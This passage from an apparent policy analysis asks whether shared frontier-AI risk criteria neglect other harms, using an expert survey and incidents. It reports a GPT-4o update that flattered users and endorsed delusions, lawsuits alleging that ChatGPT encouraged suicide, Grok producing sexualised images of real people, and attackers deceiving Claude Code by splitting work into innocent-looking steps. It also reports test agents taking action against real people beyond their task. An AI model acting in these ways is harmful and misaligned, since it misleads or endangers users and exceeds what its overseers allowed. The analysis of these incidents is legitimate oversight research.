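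The study also dates from August 2025, a month after the Code became final. If the Code has since drawn effort towards its four risks, a repeat should show many more questions on them. It could also show how many new questions cover risks outside the Code.

### What experts would put on the list

Giving a risk a small share of effort is a problem only if the risk deserves more. One way to judge that is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity of those in their own fields from 1 to 5. They also estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe within five years,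 such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage.

The five most severe risks appear below, first assuming everyone carries on as now, then assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions | In the shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Yes |
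| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

Dangerous capabilities include deception, weapons development, cyber offence and a system's ability to spread itself, so this category closely matches the shared criteria. False information here means errors that AI spreads by accident, not the deliberate manipulation covered by the European Code. The experts ranked the listed dangers at the top, alongside some unlisted ones. Even with precautions in place, they gave two further unlisted risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

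In the twelve-risk example, a shared list worked better than divided attention only if it included most of the worst dangers and these were clearly more harmful than the rest. The real list includes two of the five risks that experts ranked worst, and their ratings of those five were close together. Taken at face value, this favours more varied oversight.

The survey's estimates have limitations. Its category of catastrophe runs from $100 billion of damage to the end of civilisation, so two risks with the same probability may differ enormously in expected harm. The estimates are also probably all too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists usually give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

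Developers also couldn't do much about some of these risks by testing a model. No pre-release evaluation would detect that a product will concentrate wealth in a few firms. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy and labour protections rather than to developers' safety teams, and they didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. The shared criteria may therefore be a reasonable list of what to check in a model but too short a list of what governments should worry about.

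False information is harder to excuse on those grounds, because developers can and do measure it. They work to reduce it without pressure from frontier regulators, because customers dislike products that give false answers.

Excessive reliance on AI, the category nearest to emotional dependence, ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that worried them most. The severity scale may partly explain the difference. It covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but mental health was not among them. An expert who thought chatbots would make millions of people lonelier would have had trouble fitting that into the scale. Criteria based on this survey could leave out dependence for the same reason.

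### Staff and money

The claim of crowding out is about the people, computing time and money that a developer devotes to each type of risk. None of these studies measures those resources, and published work can move in the opposite direction. For example, a company might have 10 people working on bias in 2023 and publish their results in full. By 2026 it might have 15 but publish only two sentences, because its lawyers and public relations staff have grown cautious. Its score would fall from 3 to 1 while its effort rose by half. Another company could halve its team and keep its score by running the same public benchmark each year.

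The interviews suggest that such caution is common. Companies hold back findings that might damage their reputation or invite lawsuits, and Reuel and colleagues recommend legal protection for developers who report in good faith. If that is the main reason reports are thin, companies have become less open but are not necessarily doing less safety work. Outsiders can no longer tell whether companies are doing less of this work or only reporting less of it.

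Companies have the missing information, at least in rough form, because managers know which teams they have, how large the teams are and who moved when a deadline approached. A useful record would give the number of staff and the computing time for each main risk at regular dates, from before a new requirement until a year or two after it. Dividing these figures among risks would take care, since one test run may serve several risks and some staff work on general tools such as monitoring. Overseers could collect the figures in confidence, which would make companies less reluctant to share them.

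Reuel and colleagues asked people why evaluations happen and what prevents them. Interviewers could also ask researchers who joined a biosecurity or cyber team after 2024 what they worked on before and who, if anyone, took over that work. These questions don't require an estimate of the company's budget.

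## Incidents involving risks outside the shared criteria

Companies seldom disclose how many people work on each risk, but after a public failure they sometimes explain which tests they ran and which warnings they overrode. Lawsuits and press investigations can reveal more. An incident helps show whether shared criteria leave other risks unguarded only if the criteria omitted the risk at the time. It then matters whether the developer had tested for the risk, whether work on covered risks had taken effort away from it, and what changed afterwards.

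### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

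OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. Other changes, such as better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, may have made the flattery worse, although each had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company put too much weight on short-term feedback.

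OpenAI had several checks that might have caught this. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. Tests for invented facts and deception mostly tracked progress and did not block releases. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

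Human testers came closest to spotting the problem when some said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

In April 2025 neither the European Code nor SB 53 was in place, so the shared criteria consisted mainly of developers' own policies. Sixteen companies had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. Those that METR compared in August 2024 had thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and automated AI research, which are different in kind from sycophancy.

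OpenAI concedes that its review of general model behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. This is relative neglect, but the tracked risks did not crowd out the review of general behaviour. OpenAI blames the training change and its trust in user ratings, and does not suggest that testers were too busy with bioweapons tests. It runs its weapons and cyberattack tests on models that might be at the frontier, and this update may not have needed them because GPT-4o was nearly a year old.

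OpenAI also seems to have had the resources to run the missing test. By 2 May, a week after the release, it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A company that can add a test so soon probably had the staff for it before, so other work probably hadn't crowded the test out. But OpenAI may have taken people off other work because the failure was so public.

A better explanation is that the update was popular. In the developer's model, the motive b includes the prospect of customers leaving when something goes wrong. Here customers responded well to the fault, at least during a short trial, so the pressure that usually protects against uncovered risks favored the fault instead.

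OpenAI promised that problems such as deception and personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned trials with volunteers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI cited OpenAI's first post to explain why it might test for sycophancy, though xAI set no threshold. The European Code doesn't list sycophancy, so the incident is more likely than the Code to explain xAI's interest.

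### Dependence and self-harm

The flattering version lasted only a few days, but other complaints about ChatGPT concern users who relied on it for much longer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Many other lawsuits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who coordinated but sued separately. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider similar claims in parallel.

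One of the private October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking. These are allegations, and they don't show how often such harm occurs among more than a billion users.

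The shared criteria did not cover suicide or compulsive use linked to chatbots in 2025 and still don't. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm from a single incident, and sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations would be sixty incidents. The Code's category of harmful manipulation concerns large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it doesn't clearly include a chatbot that one lonely person can't stop using.

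OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 included answers to questions about suicide, but none covered emotional reliance. That October, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Research on emotional reliance already existed, but this change would let a poor result affect a release.

The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. These are complaints about too little safety work of every kind, and the attorneys general don't allege that work on the covered risks drew effort away from other risks. But they had no reason to look for that, because their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, which could mislead parents however the company divided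 its staff.

The lawsuits could still produce better evidence than any study has, because plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents before trial. These might show who worked on emotional reliance and whether managers ever moved them to other risks. Much of that evidence may stay confidential if the cases settle.

The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it. If they are right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to increase the risk, and b was below zero. Such a company would do nothing to reduce dependence, except incidentally through work on another risk, even if no overseer had ever asked about bioweapons.

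By late 2026 the law addressed emotional dependence, although the shared criteria did not. California passed Senate Bill 243 in September 2025, the same month as SB 53. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general are using older laws, including state privacy law in Montana's case, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August 2026. These laws and cases fill part of the gap that the frontier laws leave, though courts mostly act after people have been harmed.

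### Sexualised images from Grok

In late 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. European Newsroom reports that they had Grok replace women's clothes with bikinis and sometimes create sexualised images of minors. The images spread fastest around New Year's Eve.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to sort a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, about 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million overall. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the period at 11 days and the number of images showing children at 23,000. It also notes that the group didn't have the users' requests, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real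 people with images of invented characters. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

The version of its safety framework that xAI dated 30 December 2025, as the images were spreading, divides the company's attention as follows.

| Risk | Main safeguard | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Filters that watch conversations for specific steps, such as obtaining pathogens | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
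| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Training the model to refuse clearly criminal requests | None yet |
| Loss of control | Training for honesty, and instructions not to deceive | The model lies in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test |
| Sexual images of real people | Not among the named risks | None |

The framework's August version concentrated on weapons attacks that could cause more than 100 deaths, while the December version adopted the definition in California's law, which has a lower threshold. Neither the law nor the framework mentioned sexual images.

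The framework also presents Grok's activity on X as a safety measure, because xAI can watch public conversations there and respond quickly to the risks the document describes. The sexualised images appeared on X too. On 9 January, ten days after the framework's date, xAI limited image editing to paying users. Five days later, X stopped Grok from undressing real people in images.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that xAI had embraced sexual material to attract users and ignored internal warnings. *Media report*, Heise's summary of the investigation, adds that X's security teams had repeatedly told managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen. The investigation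 relied on insiders, some of whom may have had grievances.

In principle, work on covered risks is most likely to crowd out other safety work in a team this small. If one of three people spends a month on a bioweapons test, that takes a third of the team's time for the month. But warnings had already reached xAI's managers, so more staff would have helped only if the managers had listened. xAI also doesn't seem to have worked hard on the covered risks. Fortune (2025) noted in July that it had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and meeting a limit that lets a model lie in nearly half of a test's cases would take little effort away from other work.

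The safeguards at xAI's competitors are a stronger argument against blaming shared criteria. OpenAI and Google faced much the same list of dangers, yet according to the investigation, the largest AI companies typically have strict rules in this area. If the list had caused the neglect, we would expect their safeguards to be weak too. xAI's wish to make Grok popular better explains why it was unusual.

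xAI was also answerable to overseers who used other criteria. In Britain, as Fortune (2026) reported, the technology secretary told X to deal with the images urgently, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted the company. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, reports that the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which already obliged X to assess and reduce systemic risks from its service. That open-ended duty resembles the one in the AI Code of Practice, and it did not prevent the harm either.

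The EU then agreed in May to ban such systems, a decision that RTÉ's *EU to ban AI systems generating sexualised deepfakes* links to the outrage over Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites.

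The ban's wording may matter as much as its enforcement. It covers realistic material that shows, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person in "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate point covers child sexual abuse material. Altered photographs of women in bikinis helped to cause the scandal, but they may show neither intimate parts nor explicit activities. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle the question.

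xAI's own list of dangers changed less than the law did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, measures behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and adds assessments of weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Refusing to make sexual images could fall under malicious use, but it isn't a category of its own. It isn't one in the framework that xAI issued in June either.

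### Harm from covered risks

Risks covered by the shared criteria also cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking steps and told the model they were doing legitimate security testing. Cyberattacks were one of the risks that developers and overseers tested for most, and Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills before release. Such tests measure what a model can do, but they don't prevent users from deceiving it.

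In another case, an overseer's own test caused the harm. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the case in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Institute was testing AI agents' skill at cyberattacks and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. It says several other organisations had similar incidents.

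The lack of a test doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the harm. Even if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, it might have released the update because users liked it, just as it overrode its human testers.

Comparing how well models resist misuse in different areas avoids some of this difficulty, because the same testers can try to break every safeguard. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* summarises the Institute's red-teaming, in which staff acting as attackers found ways around the safeguards of every frontier model they tested. Some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat, but weaknesses remained, particularly outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse. This is good evidence that some areas are relatively neglected, but those areas may include risks the shared criteria cover, such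 as cyberattack.

Incidents are much harder to interpret, because they come to light only when something has gone wrong. If developers neglected 20 risks outside the shared criteria and three led to scandals, the record of scandals would be the same as if they had neglected only those three and handled the other 17 well. The record also omits any case in which a company tested for such a risk, found a problem and fixed it quietly. Crash records revealed the gap in rear-seat protection, but nobody has comparable figures for chatbot users.

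OpenAI, the EU and American state courts did pay attention after harm occurred, but all three harms were easy to attribute. The images were public and campaigners could count them, and bereaved parents had transcripts and a company to sue. Discrimination by hiring software is seldom so visible, and overseers who add risks to their criteria only after a scandal will tend to miss harms like that.

### Risks that arise before release

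The AI Security Institute warns in its statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that the rapid progress of AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The Institute wants to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and isn't trying to impose requirements.

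Every overseer's list of risks includes loss of control, but most outside checks examine a nearly finished model shortly before release. An agent that a company uses for its own research can cause damage long before then, so a longer list would not close this gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. NIST also found too little monitoring after release.

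Some bodies have begun to treat the stage of development as a separate problem. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British oversight of AI. One is the lack of controls on training, internal use and containment. Another, which concerns the kind of danger, is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. None of this would have helped with Grok, which was already public when the harm occurred.

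The GovAI paper proposes giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, including to staff and internal documents. Heads of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. Under the proposal, the assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. These subjects are closely related to loss of control, so the new checks would add to the attention given to a risk the shared criteria already cover. A company that used its existing staff to handle the checks might do less about other dangers.

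An evaluator inside a company could see what other work the safety checks were replacing, which no outside test can show. At OpenAI in April 2025, such an evaluator could have heard testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release. Whether the evaluator would have acted on those doubts depends on whether they saw flattery as part of model alignment.
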